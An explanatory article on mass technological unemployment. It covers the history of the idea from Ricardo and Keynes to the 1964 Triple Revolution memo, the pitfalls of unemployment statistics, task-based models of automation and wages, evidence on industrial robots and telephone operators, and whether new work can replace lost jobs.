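# Mass technological unemployment: how automation could leave most people without work, and who would receive the income

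## What mass technological unemployment means and where the idea comes from

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when machines take over work faster than displaced people find other work. Economists have argued about it since the Industrial Revolution, mostly as a local and temporary problem in which the workers of a declining trade suffer but their children find other work. Mass technological unemployment is the possibility that the problem becomes widespread and permanent. In the usual version, a small number of firms own the machines, software and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do most production. Output is higher than ever, but these firms employ few people, and most people have no job that pays enough to live on.

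A task is a single type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Automation moves a task from people to machines or software, so a tool that helps a person do the task faster is not automation. Capital means everything productive other than human labor, including machines, buildings, software and computers. The labor share is the fraction of national income paid for work, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to owners as profit, interest and rent.

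In an imaginary country of 1,000 adults, 600 have jobs that pay $50,000 a year. Their wages total $30 million of a $50 million national income, so the labor share is 60% and the capital share is 40%. Automation then doubles national income to $100 million but leaves only 60 people in work, at the same salary. Wages fall to $3 million and the labor share to 3%. Income per head has doubled, but 540 people have lost their pay, and the other $97 million goes to the owners of the machines. If every adult owned an equal share of the machines, each would receive $97,000 a year without working. If ten people owned them all, each of the ten would receive $9.7 million, and everyone else without a job would receive nothing.

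### Three versions of the scenario

People use the same phrase for three different futures, and an argument against one of them often leaves the others standing.

The mildest form is transitional unemployment. Machines displace workers faster than new work appears, so for years or decades many people are out of work. Employment and wages eventually recover, though perhaps too late for someone who lost a job at fifty.

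With low-wage employment, by contrast, everyone who wants a job can find one, but machines do the same work so cheaply that employers will pay people very little. In the imaginary country, all 600 workers might keep their jobs at $5,000 a year. Wages would total $3 million and the labor share would be 3%, as in the case where 540 people lost their jobs, but the number of unemployed would not change.

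In another version, there is little paid work because machines do nearly everything, and few people need to work or could find an employer if they tried. The extreme case is full automation, where machines can do every task that people are paid to do. This version can bring disaster or lasting leisure, depending on whether people have an income from some other source.

Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll of US economists. Fewer than 10% agreed that AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years, and almost two-thirds were uncertain. However, more than half expected AI to hurt the earning potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers.

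### Why a low unemployment rate can mislead

The unemployment rate is a narrower measure than its name suggests. The US figures come from a monthly household survey, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* sets out who falls into which group. An unemployed person had no work in the survey week, was available for work, and made at least one active effort to find a job in the previous four weeks. (People on temporary layoff need not search.) Reading job advertisements without answering any does not count as an effort. The labor force is everyone who is employed or unemployed, and three ratios follow:

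- unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ labor force
- labor force participation rate = labor force ÷ adult population
- employment-population ratio = employed ÷ adult population

When unemployed people stop looking for work, they no longer count as unemployed or as part of the labor force, so the unemployment rate falls although nobody has found a job. The agency also publishes broader rates. One of them, U-4, includes discouraged workers, who want a job and could take one but have stopped searching because they think there is nothing for them. To count as discouraged, they must have searched within the past twelve months, or since their last job if it ended within that time.

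The effect is large. Suppose the imaginary country starts with 600 people working and 25 looking for work, and machines then eliminate 100 jobs.

| Situation | Unemployment rate | U-4 | Participation rate | Employment-population ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the job losses | 4.0% | 4.0% | 62.5% | 60% |
| All 100 look for work | 20.0% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 50% |
| All 100 have recently given up | 4.8% | 20.0% | 52.5% | 50% |
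| All 100 gave up more than a year ago | 4.8% | 4.8% | 52.5% | 50% |

In the last row, a sixth of all jobs have permanently disappeared, yet both unemployment rates are close to their starting values. Only the two ratios that divide by the whole adult population still reflect the loss. Those ratios also fall when people retire or stay in school longer, so economists often look at the employment ratio for people of prime working age.

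In November 2026 the US unemployment rate fell to 4.0% although the number of jobs also fell slightly. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed the lower rate to people leaving the labor force. But Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, doubted that the labor force was shrinking and noted that the prime-age employment ratio had held at 80.7%.

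Low-wage employment is even harder to see in these numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classes anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week as employed, whatever the pay. U-6, its broadest unemployment rate, also counts people who want full-time work but can find only part-time hours. None of its six rates counts a full-time worker whose wage has fallen to a tenth of what it was. The labor share is the place to look for such wage losses.

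### Ricardo's machine

The English economist David Ricardo gave the worry a serious theory in 1821, when he added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to retract an earlier opinion. He had believed that stocking-makers displaced by a machine suffered no lasting harm, because the capital that used to pay them still existed and its owner would hire them to make something else. He now saw that the capital might go into the machine itself instead of wages.

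In his example, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is in food and other necessities that pay the year's wages. The workers produce £15,000 worth of goods, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. The next year he has half of his men build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessities. He spends his usual £2,000 on himself, which leaves £5,500 for wages. His capital is still £20,000 and his profit is still £2,000 a year, but the fund that pays wages has shrunk by 58%. From then on the business produces £7,500 a year instead of £15,000. In modern terms, its labor share has dropped from 87% to 73%, but the workers lose more from the halving of output.

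Ricardo argued that an owner might install a machine that halves output because he cares about profit, not total output. The first owners to adopt the machine earn extra profit until competitors catch up. After that, the same £2,000 profit buys more because goods are cheaper. Ricardo concluded that workers' hostility to machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

The result assumes that wages come out of a stock of goods set aside beforehand, the wage fund, and that the machine arrives suddenly. Ricardo relaxed the second assumption, writing that inventions spread gradually and mostly absorb new savings rather than the existing wage fund. Cheaper goods also let owners save more and, in time, hire more. He opposed any discouragement of machinery because he thought capital would move abroad and employ nobody at home. But he also described a case that is closer to the modern scenario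 because output can rise. A farmer with a hundred men finds that he could grow a larger crop by feeding horses the food that now goes to fifty of them. If he switches, the men are worse off unless his extra income is large enough to employ them as well as the horses.

In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth found no evidence of large-scale technological unemployment during the Industrial Revolution. Early machines could do only a limited range of tasks, and they created new industries and raised demand for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Some groups still fared badly. Factories wiped out the handloom weavers and frame knitters quite rapidly after 1815, and the incomes of most home-based workers fell while factory wages rose. Gains for workers in general came late. The paper cites one estimate that British wages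 in the mid-1850s were less than 30% above their 1780s level, and by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. Ricardo was therefore wrong about lasting redundancy, at least for the century that followed him, but he was right that a country could grow richer for decades while many of its workers gained little.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

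The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the term familiar in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay he revised as the Great Depression set in. He defined technological unemployment as the joblessness that results when we find ways to save labor faster than we find new uses for it. Keynes expected the new uses to catch up, and he called the condition "only a temporary phase of maladjustment".

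Keynes was optimistic about the long run. He predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, which requires growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year. People would then have satisfied the needs that do not depend on outdoing their neighbors, and would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He worried mainly that they would not know how to use their free time.

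Keynes's forecast of shorter hours was reasonable when he made it. Mokyr and colleagues note that the average week in US manufacturing fell from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, a trend that would have reached about 25 hours by 2015 had it continued. Across the highly industrialized Western economies, yearly hours per worker halved between 1870 and 1998, from roughly 2,950 to 1,500, but the fifteen-hour week he forecast would mean fewer than 800. Leisure also grew unevenly. Between 1965 and 2003, Americans who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of it a week, while college graduates gained less than one. According to *Labor's Paradise Lost*, a Project Syndicate essay on the forecast, hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that.

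That last point relates to the weakness in Keynes's argument. If hourly pay rises eightfold, fifteen hours of work earn what 120 hours earned before, which was more than two full weeks' wages in an American factory in 1930. Workers can then easily afford short hours. But this works only as long as pay keeps up with output, and Keynes says little in the essay about what happens if it does not.

In the decade after the essay, unemployment stayed high and economists disagreed about the cause. The labor economist Ewan Clague wrote in 1935 that machines would go on displacing workers faster than the economy reabsorbed them. Edna Lonigan of the US Department of Labor replied in 1939 that unemployment had little to do with machines and blamed a failure of the price system. High unemployment during a slump could not show who was right, because weak spending also puts people out of work.

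### The Triple Revolution memorandum

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that, unlike Keynes, did not call technological unemployment temporary. Its 26 signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the writer Michael Harrington. The three revolutions were nuclear weapons, the demand for human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee was most concerned about cybernation, which it expected to yield almost unlimited output with ever less human labor.

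The committee was more concerned with income than with work. It argued that industrial societies distribute income mainly through jobs. When machines replace workers, those workers live on small relief payments and can buy little, so firms produce less than they could and more people lose their jobs. Poverty then spreads in a country that has the capacity to end it. The committee proposed separating income from jobs by giving every individual and family an adequate income as a matter of right. For the transition, it also wanted public works, low-cost housing and 100,000 additional teachers a year.

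Official statistics showed 4 million unemployed, about 5.5% of the labor force. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution estimated that over 8 million people wanted jobs and had none, which would make the rate about 10%. It took the steady official figure as a sign that people had given up looking for work.

The committee's prediction about jobs was wrong. It calculated that private industry had created on its own only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957–1962, and it expected no significant private job creation in the coming years. But that period included two recessions. The private sector went on hiring, and unemployment fell later in the decade as the Vietnam War raised demand. A federal study found no long-term technological unemployment, though it acknowledged that machines displaced many people in the short term and recommended help for them. The proposal for a guaranteed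 income did not depend on when mass unemployment would arrive, and it has returned with each new wave of concern about automation.

### Two questions

Three failed or premature alarms are a reason for caution about a fourth. But jobs recovered in those cases because machines could do only part of what people do, so the earlier alarms are weaker evidence than they seem. The machines of the nineteenth century replaced strength and dexterity, but they could not read, compare or reason. Mokyr and colleagues wrote in 2015 that if AI and robotics acquired such abilities, it was "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different, although they noted that people had often said so before. The first thing to find out is therefore whether paid work will disappear or merely change again, which depends on what machines can do, what they cost and which new tasks remain for people.

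The other question is who receives the income if paid work disappears. For centuries, landowners without jobs weren't called unemployed because they had income from rent. Most people today own too little to live without a wage.

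## How automation takes work away and when it lowers wages

Automation removes work one task at a time, so economists now mostly analyze it with a model built on tasks instead of jobs. Joseph Zeira published an early version in 1998, and *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) applied a later one to industrial robots. The model explains why automation can either raise or lower pay.

### The task model

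Making a car involves tasks such as designing it, buying parts, assembling them and welding them. For each task, a firm compares two costs and picks the lower one:

- cost with a worker = hourly wage ÷ units the worker completes in an hour
- cost with a machine = hourly rental cost ÷ units the machine completes in an hour

A machine's rental cost covers wear and the interest on its price. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and checks 20 invoices an hour costs $1.50 per invoice. Software with a rental cost of $6 an hour that checks three invoices an hour costs $2 per invoice, so the clerk keeps the task. If a better version checks ten an hour for the same $6, the cost drops to 60 cents per invoice and the firm switches. The clerk could then win the task back only by working for less than $12 an hour.

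In this model, automation means that machines improve until they can do a task at lower cost than people, so capital performs more tasks. A machine completely replaces the worker in that task, but machines and workers doing different tasks usually still need each other. A car welded by machines, for example, still needs a designer.

Acemoglu and Restrepo separate three effects of automation on the demand for labor. The displacement effect lowers demand when a task moves to machines. The productivity effect raises demand when cheaper production makes the economy larger and people buy more of everything, including things that still take human work. The composition effect arises because an industry that automates can cut its prices, win customers from other industries and hire more people for its remaining human tasks.

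Better machines do not always displace workers. Restrepo (2023) points out in *Automation* that a factory that replaces a steam engine with an electric motor improves a task machines already did. Such improvements raise output without taking tasks from workers, and they can benefit all workers equally. Forecasters who treat all technology alike will therefore miss the harm that automation can do.

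### How much output has to grow

A simple identity connects these forces to pay:

wage = labor share × output per worker

Total wages equal output times the labor share, by definition. Suppose a country produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages, and automation then cuts the labor share from 60% to 54%. If output rises by 5%, total wages fall to 56.7. If it rises by 15%, they increase to 62.1. Output must rise by 11.1% (60 ÷ 54 ≈ 1.111) to keep total wages at 60. The further the labor share falls, the more output must rise to make up for it, and a drop to 30% would require output to double.

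A machine can displace workers whether it saves a firm a lot of money or a little. If the software had cost $1.45 per invoice, the firm would still have switched to save five cents, and the clerk would still have lost the whole task. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but makes production only slightly cheaper, so that it has the full displacement effect and almost no productivity effect. Automation that cuts costs drastically is therefore often better for workers than automation that saves little, even though it looks more threatening.

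### Why the supply of capital matters

Output can also grow because the economy adds machines, and wages depend heavily on how easily it can add them. Suppose production consists of 100 tasks, buyers always spend an equal amount on each, and people do 60 of them. Machines then take over six of those 60 tasks at a cost 25% below that of workers.

| Situation | Output | Labor share | Total wages | Rental cost of machines |
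|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60% | 60 | – |
| No machines can be added | 101.0 | 54% | 54.5 | up 16% |
| Any number can be added at the old cost | 114.7 | 54% | 61.9 | unchanged |

When the stock of machines is fixed, the six tasks compete with the other 40 for the same equipment. Machine owners collect higher rents, output barely grows, and wages fall by 9%. When investors will supply any amount of capital at the old return (perfectly elastic supply), the stock of machines grows by 32% and wages rise by 3%. Even a 2% cost saving would then raise wages slightly, to 60.1.

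Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, proved a general version of the favorable case. They assume that doubling all inputs doubles output (constant returns to scale), that markets are competitive and that the interest rate stays the same. With one kind of good, whatever capital does not take goes to workers:

total wages = output − (interest rate + depreciation rate) × capital

Firms add machines until the last one brings in only what it costs. New machines therefore only cover their cost, and the old ones earn the same return as before, so the whole gain from better technology goes to wages. With many kinds of goods, the average real wage still rises as long as investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data show that they have become cheaper. If people can also move freely between occupations, every type of worker gains.

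This is the strongest theoretical argument against the fear that machines impoverish workers as a class, but its conditions matter. It concerns the average wage, so most workers could lose while a few gain a lot. It also compares economies that have finished adjusting, which can take decades. Caselli and Manning list several ways in which it could fail:

- Some other input, such as a rare earth needed for robots, could become scarce, and its owners would then take the gains.
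- Technology could let firms raise their prices further above their costs.
- Interest rates could rise.
- Robots could become identical to people, in which case labor would stop being scarce at all.

Workers in their model also accept any wage above zero, so harm appears as low pay and not as joblessness.

In practice the supply of capital lies somewhere between the two extremes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, assumes that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental cost. This is half the value used in earlier work, because much of the evidence points to a less elastic supply. In the paper's illustration, AI does 12% of all work at about 36% lower cost. The average wage rises by 1.9% under this assumption, compared with 5.5% if the supply of capital were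 perfectly elastic.

They also derive how elastic the supply of capital must be for wages to rise. If every use of AI replaces a worker and no new tasks appear, their formula gives a threshold of about 2.7 for a 36% cost saving and about 7.3 for an 18% saving. With their assumed elasticity of 3, wages would rise in the first case and fall in the second. So-so automation, which saves little, can therefore lower even the average wage when investment responds slowly.

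### Is the labor share too high for workers' own good?

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) argues that the fall in the US labor share from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019 has raised wages, though many people take it as a sign that automation is hurting workers. The paper shows that, for a given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at a particular labor share. When the labor share is above that level, workers receive a large fraction of an output that is smaller than it could be, and further automation raises their pay.

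One study fitted a standard production function to US data for 1954–2019 and to roughly 26 years of data for eleven other industrialized countries. It estimates that the labor share in all twelve countries is above the level that maximizes wages. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labor share (for example, from 60% to 59.4%) would raise the average wage by 2.4%. The study attributes about 16% of US real wage growth since 1954 to the falling labor share.

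These are large effects. Applied to the drop from 60% to 54%, the US estimate implies that wages would rise by roughly a quarter with no additional machines, whereas they fell by 9% in the fixed-capital example above. The difference comes from how the production function treats a change in the labor share. When capital and labor substitute for each other at an elasticity of one, which is close to the 0.92 that Autor and Kausik estimate for the United States, the effect simplifies to:

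percentage wage gain from a 1% fall in the labor share ≈ labor share × ln(capital per hour of work) − 1

The result depends on the unit used to measure capital. Take a country with a labor share of 0.6 and $180 of capital per hour of work. If capital is measured in dollars, the natural logarithm of 180 is 5.2 and wages rise by 2.1%. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, the logarithm of 0.18 is −1.7 and wages fall by 2.0%. Fitting the regression to data does not correct this, because the regression fixes the coefficient on the decisive term at one and estimates only an intercept and a correction to it.

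The general theorem does not have this problem, but applying it requires knowing how much more cheaply machines do the newly automated tasks, which cannot be worked out from the labor share and the capital stock. The finding about the twelve countries is therefore weak evidence that more automation would raise pay. Autor and Kausik add that their conclusion assumes competition, and that they would expect wages to fall along with the labor share if the labor share fell because firms gained market power.

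### Which workers gain and which lose

Averages hide most of what happens to particular groups. In the simplest version of the model that Restrepo reviews, workers who cannot move to other tasks face this change:

change in the group's wage ≈ (growth of output − share of the group's tasks lost) ÷ elasticity of substitution between tasks

The elasticity measures how much more of a task firms use when it becomes cheaper relative to other tasks. Suppose clerks lose 10% of their tasks, output grows by 3% and the elasticity is 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use. The clerks' wage then falls by 14%, because the same number of people compete for fewer tasks. A group's real wages fall only if its members have trouble moving to other work and the cost savings are small. If they could move easily, they would spread out over other work and everyone would share the gain. Restrepo reports an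 estimate that automation has raised US wage levels by about 6% since 1980, a small gain for four decades. The wages of Americans without college degrees stagnated over that period.

Automation's effect on wages and employment depends on more than the number of tasks lost. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* compares two clerical occupations that computers changed over the past four decades. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39% while their employment fell 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13% while their employment rose 175%.

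Autor and Thompson explain the contrast by how much expertise the remaining work requires. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, the easy part of the job, and left reconciliation and problem-solving. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and those who could earned more. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over the tracking and price calculations that had required training, and left mostly counting and stocking. Many more people could do that work, so employment grew and pay fell.

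An occupation's total pay, the number of jobs multiplied by average pay, reflects changes in both. Total pay for accounting clerks fell by about 5%, even though each remaining clerk earned far more. For inventory clerks, it rose to about 2.4 times its old level, even though each clerk earned less. Neither the wage nor the number of jobs is therefore enough on its own to show whether automation has reduced demand for an occupation.

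Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. This is stronger evidence than the two occupations alone, which could be a coincidence, and online shopping also raised demand for warehouse work. They measured expertise by how specialized the vocabulary in each task description is. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%, and employment tended to move in the opposite direction. Something else could have driven both changes, but an increase in the supply of qualified workers explains why pay can fall while hiring grows, which lost demand alone cannot explain.

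### What industrial robots did to jobs and pay

Industrial robots give the clearest evidence on automation because they replace people at specific tasks such as welding, painting and packaging. Between 1993 and 2007, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from the industries it already had and how fast European firms in those industries were adopting robots. Comparing zones by their actual number of robots could have been misleading, since a declining factory town might buy robots because it was in trouble.

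One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults with jobs in a zone by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, relative to a zone with no exposure to robots. That is about six lost jobs per robot, some of them in local shops and services that lost customers. More exposed zones had not been doing worse between 1970 and 1990, and other kinds of machinery and computing equipment were not linked to similar losses. These findings support the view that robots caused the losses and the model's distinction between automation and other technology.

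The national effect of robots is smaller than the local one because people elsewhere buy the cheaper goods and share in the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that, nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of adults with jobs by 0.2 percentage points, or two jobs per 1,000 adults, and lowers wages by 0.42%. The employment loss works out to 3.3 jobs per robot. These national figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on a model of trade between areas.

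In Germany, by contrast, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used a similar exposure measure and found that new service jobs fully offset the losses in manufacturing. An earlier version, Südekum, Dauth and colleagues' *German Robots*, estimated that each robot destroyed two manufacturing jobs, about 275,000 in total between 1994 and 2014. Existing employees mostly kept their jobs, perhaps partly because of the high legal costs of firing, and took on new tasks in the same plant. The job losses therefore fell on young people whom factories never hired. Wages and the labor share fell while productivity rose, according to a 2018 presentation of the work, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues' *Adjusting to Robots*.

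International comparisons look more favorable. *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment* (Robohub, 2015), by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, summarizes their study of 14 industries in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007. Robots raised productivity and wages and did not significantly change total hours worked. But according to Restrepo's review, moving from no robots to the car industry's level of robot use at least roughly doubled output per worker, while average wages rose by about a tenth. Most of the additional income therefore went to capital.

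Firms that adopt robots often hire more people, but this does not mean that robots create jobs overall. Restrepo shows that an adopter can grow by taking customers from competitors, who then shed workers. Comparisons between firms cannot show what happens to total employment, so the comparisons between whole areas are stronger evidence of the overall effect.

Two reviews of research on robots found average effects near zero. *Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) combined 644 estimates for employment and 195 for wages and found minimal effects overall, with adverse ones in the United States and in manufacturing. *Robots and wages* (2025) combined 2,468 wage estimates from 55 papers. It also found that researchers who focus on the United States tend to select negative results, so the harm there may be somewhat exaggerated. These averages are a poor guide to machines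 that would take over many kinds of work at once, because they describe machines that took over a narrow set of physical tasks in a few industries, while displaced workers could still find work elsewhere.

In the American study, about three-quarters of the additional jobless left the labor force and were not counted as unemployed, so the unemployment rate did not reflect most of the job losses. More people drew disability and retirement benefits. Wage income in the exposed zones fell sharply, but income from other sources did not rise significantly, probably because many of the robots' owners lived elsewhere.

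## Whether new jobs would replace the lost ones

The range of paid work has widened for two centuries, even as machines replaced most weavers and farm workers. If machines only took over tasks, that range would have narrowed. Whether mass unemployment is possible depends largely on why it widened instead, and on whether the reasons would still hold with much more capable machines.

### Where replacement work comes from

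Whether an industry that automates ends up with more workers depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls in line with the labor that each unit takes, then:

jobs after = jobs before × (growth factor of output per worker)^(elasticity − 1)

Suppose 100 people make shirts, and a machine doubles what each of them produces and halves the price. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, sales rise to 2.8 times their old level and the industry needs 141 people. If it is 0.5, sales rise by only 41% and the industry needs 71. Elasticity tends to fall as people own more shirts, because someone who already has thirty is unlikely to buy many more when the price drops. An industry can therefore add workers in the early years of automation and shed them later.

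Self-checkout is a case where demand has low elasticity. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant. Output per worker rises, but nobody buys more groceries because of the kiosks, so employment falls.

The productivity effect can still create jobs elsewhere if the shop cuts its prices and customers spend what they save on restaurant meals, physiotherapy or haircuts. But this won't give the former cashiers work if machines also provide those services, or if the cashiers can't do the new jobs.

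Both routes bring back jobs in kinds of work that already exist. People also move into new tasks, such as protecting computer networks from hackers, which nobody did for a living in 1940. Economists call the resulting rise in labor demand reinstatement. In the model in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), new tasks always raise the labor share, because people do more of the steps in production.

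### Measuring new work

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much new tasks had offset automation in the United States. They took the changes in each industry's labor share and subtracted the part that changes in wages and capital costs would explain. They counted any remaining fall as displacement by automation and any remaining rise as reinstatement by new tasks.

| Period | Displacement, per year | Reinstatement, per year |
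|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% |

New tasks made up for almost all of the labor demand lost to automation in the first forty years, but only half of it in the next thirty, because displacement sped up by nearly half and reinstatement slowed by a quarter. A net loss of 0.35% a year reduces labor demand by about 10% over thirty years, before counting any gain from a larger economy. The estimate is indirect because it is based on changes in each industry's labor share. Anything else that lowers that share, such as firms gaining market power, is counted as automation, and when an industry automates some tasks while inventing others, only the difference is measured.

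Job titles give a more direct count of new kinds of work. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of the job titles people write on its forms, and adds a title when enough people report work that fits no existing entry. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index and estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work.

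The 60% figure, now a standard reply to fears about automation, is probably too high. The public data do not show how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that workers were spread evenly across titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, this method counts 5% of its workers as doing new work. A later study, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), matched the index to what individual people had written on their forms and found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 held titles introduced since 1970. The older method gives about one in three. The error should be smaller for titles that have had many decades to spread, so the true figure for 1940–2018 may be well below 60% but still above 30%.

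The later study found no sign that new work is becoming scarcer. In 1950, 7.2% of workers held job titles introduced in the previous two decades, or 3.6% per decade, and the recent figure is equivalent to 3.7% per decade. The two rates are only roughly comparable because workers move into new titles gradually.

Automation does not seem to produce this work. For the 2024 study, Autor and his coauthors compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. They separated inventions that resemble what workers do, such as a mail-sorting machine, from inventions that improve what an occupation delivers, such as a better solar panel for electricians to install. New job titles appeared where inventions improved an occupation's output or where demand for that output grew. Inventions that replaced workers' tasks reduced employment and did not lead to new titles in the same occupations.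 New work therefore depends on inventions that improve an occupation's output and on growing demand, neither of which has to speed up when automation does.

New jobs have also shifted away from the people who most need them. In 1950, more than four in ten workers in new job titles were in mid-wage production or clerical jobs. In the recent data, more than four in ten are in professional and managerial jobs, and much of the new work open to people without a degree is in low-paid health and personal services. Younger and more educated workers are the most likely to hold new jobs, so a middle-aged clerk who loses a job may qualify for little of the new work, even if it is plentiful.

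### British wages, American farms and telephone exchanges

In Britain, output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12%, according to the economic historian Robert Allen's figures, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019). Allen named the period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. If both figures used the same prices, workers' share of output would have fallen by almost a quarter (1.12 ÷ 1.46 ≈ 0.77). Allen's paper *Engels' Pause* (2009) also reports that the profit rate doubled and that wages began to keep up with productivity only after the middle of the 19th century.

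Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes that machines took income from workers. He estimates that labor's share changed little, because pay kept pace with productivity when measured in the prices of the goods workers made and lagged only when measured in the prices of the goods they bought. With Allen's figures, this would mean that workers' purchases became about 30% more expensive relative to British output. Crafts attributes much of the wage stagnation to slow technical progress, so the period may be a poor precedent for rapid labor-saving technology.

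Farming is the largest example of lost work. About 41% of American workers worked on farms in 1900 and about 2% did in 2000, yet total employment more than quadrupled. Demand for food rises little when prices fall, so cheaper food did not save farm jobs. Households used the savings to buy manufactured goods and later health care, education and entertainment, and those industries hired workers. Farming's share of the workforce fell by an average of only 0.4 percentage points a year, slow enough for much of the decline to happen as farmers' children chose other work.

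Telephone exchanges lost their workers much faster. In the early twentieth century an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, and almost all operators were young, white, American-born women. From about 1920 AT&T installed mechanical switches and dials that let callers connect their own calls. The share of working women exposed to the change was similar to the share of American workers who are now cashiers or customer service staff. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with almost 2,600 that did not. A city usually switched all its subscribers at once, which made it possible to compare conditions before and after.

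The number of young telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city automated its exchanges, but the share of young women with any job stayed at about 40% in later cohorts. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share employed as waitresses rose by 0.8 points and as typists or secretaries by 0.5 points. Their occupations paid about 1% less on average. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross infer that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

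The loss of telephone operator jobs is the best evidence that an economy can absorb the sudden end of a common job. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out, at the usual 5% significance level, a fall in employment as large as the number of operator jobs lost. The recovery also depended on other employers hiring. In manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, the job losses seem to have outweighed the new demand for workers.

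Women who were already operators did worse, which employment statistics for the next generation would not have shown. Those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working ten years later than operators in cities that had not switched. Operators who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. In a federal survey of 78 displaced operators, 18 had gone back to the telephone company a year later and 33 had found work in other industries, often after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay. The other 27 had no reported job.

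### Horses and tractors

Tractors displaced both farmhands and horses, and the horses did not move into other work. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief argued that human labor would lose importance as horses' labor had. In a passage that Autor and colleagues quote, he wrote that tractors had "first diminished and then eliminated" the role of horses in farming.

The history of horses also shows that decades of rising demand for labor don't guarantee that the demand will last. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, while railways spread across the country. Trains took over long journeys, but people and goods still had to reach the station, so railways increased the need for horses. Someone in 1900 could have cited sixty years of evidence that new technology created work for horses. Then engines became small and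 cheap enough for short trips and field work, and by 1960 only about 3 million animals were left.

People did better than horses in the twentieth century because they can learn thousands of different tasks, while horses had little to offer besides pulling and carrying. That versatility protects people only as long as they have some valuable ability that machines lack. In Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that AI could make intelligence as cheap as engines made physical strength.

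Economists also argue from comparative advantage that people would still have work even if machines were better at everything. The number of machines is limited, so it is most profitable to use them where their lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. The theory is sound, but it shows only that people could find work at some wage. They would have to work for less than the machine costs, and Autor and colleagues note that this cost keeps falling and may end up below what a person needs to live on. Something similar happened to horses, which could still pull plows in 1950 but whose work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

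Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own the machines that replace them, pass laws that reserve some jobs for humans, and choose to pay for work done by other people. These differences make it much less likely that people would fare as badly as horses did, but only the laws and the spending would keep people in work.

### Are new jobs made of old abilities?

New tasks protect workers only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines. In the past, people had this advantage at first because machines were built for particular tasks. A dial switch could connect calls but couldn't type letters, so the woman it replaced could become a typist. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that a sufficiently general machine would leave displaced workers no such alternative.

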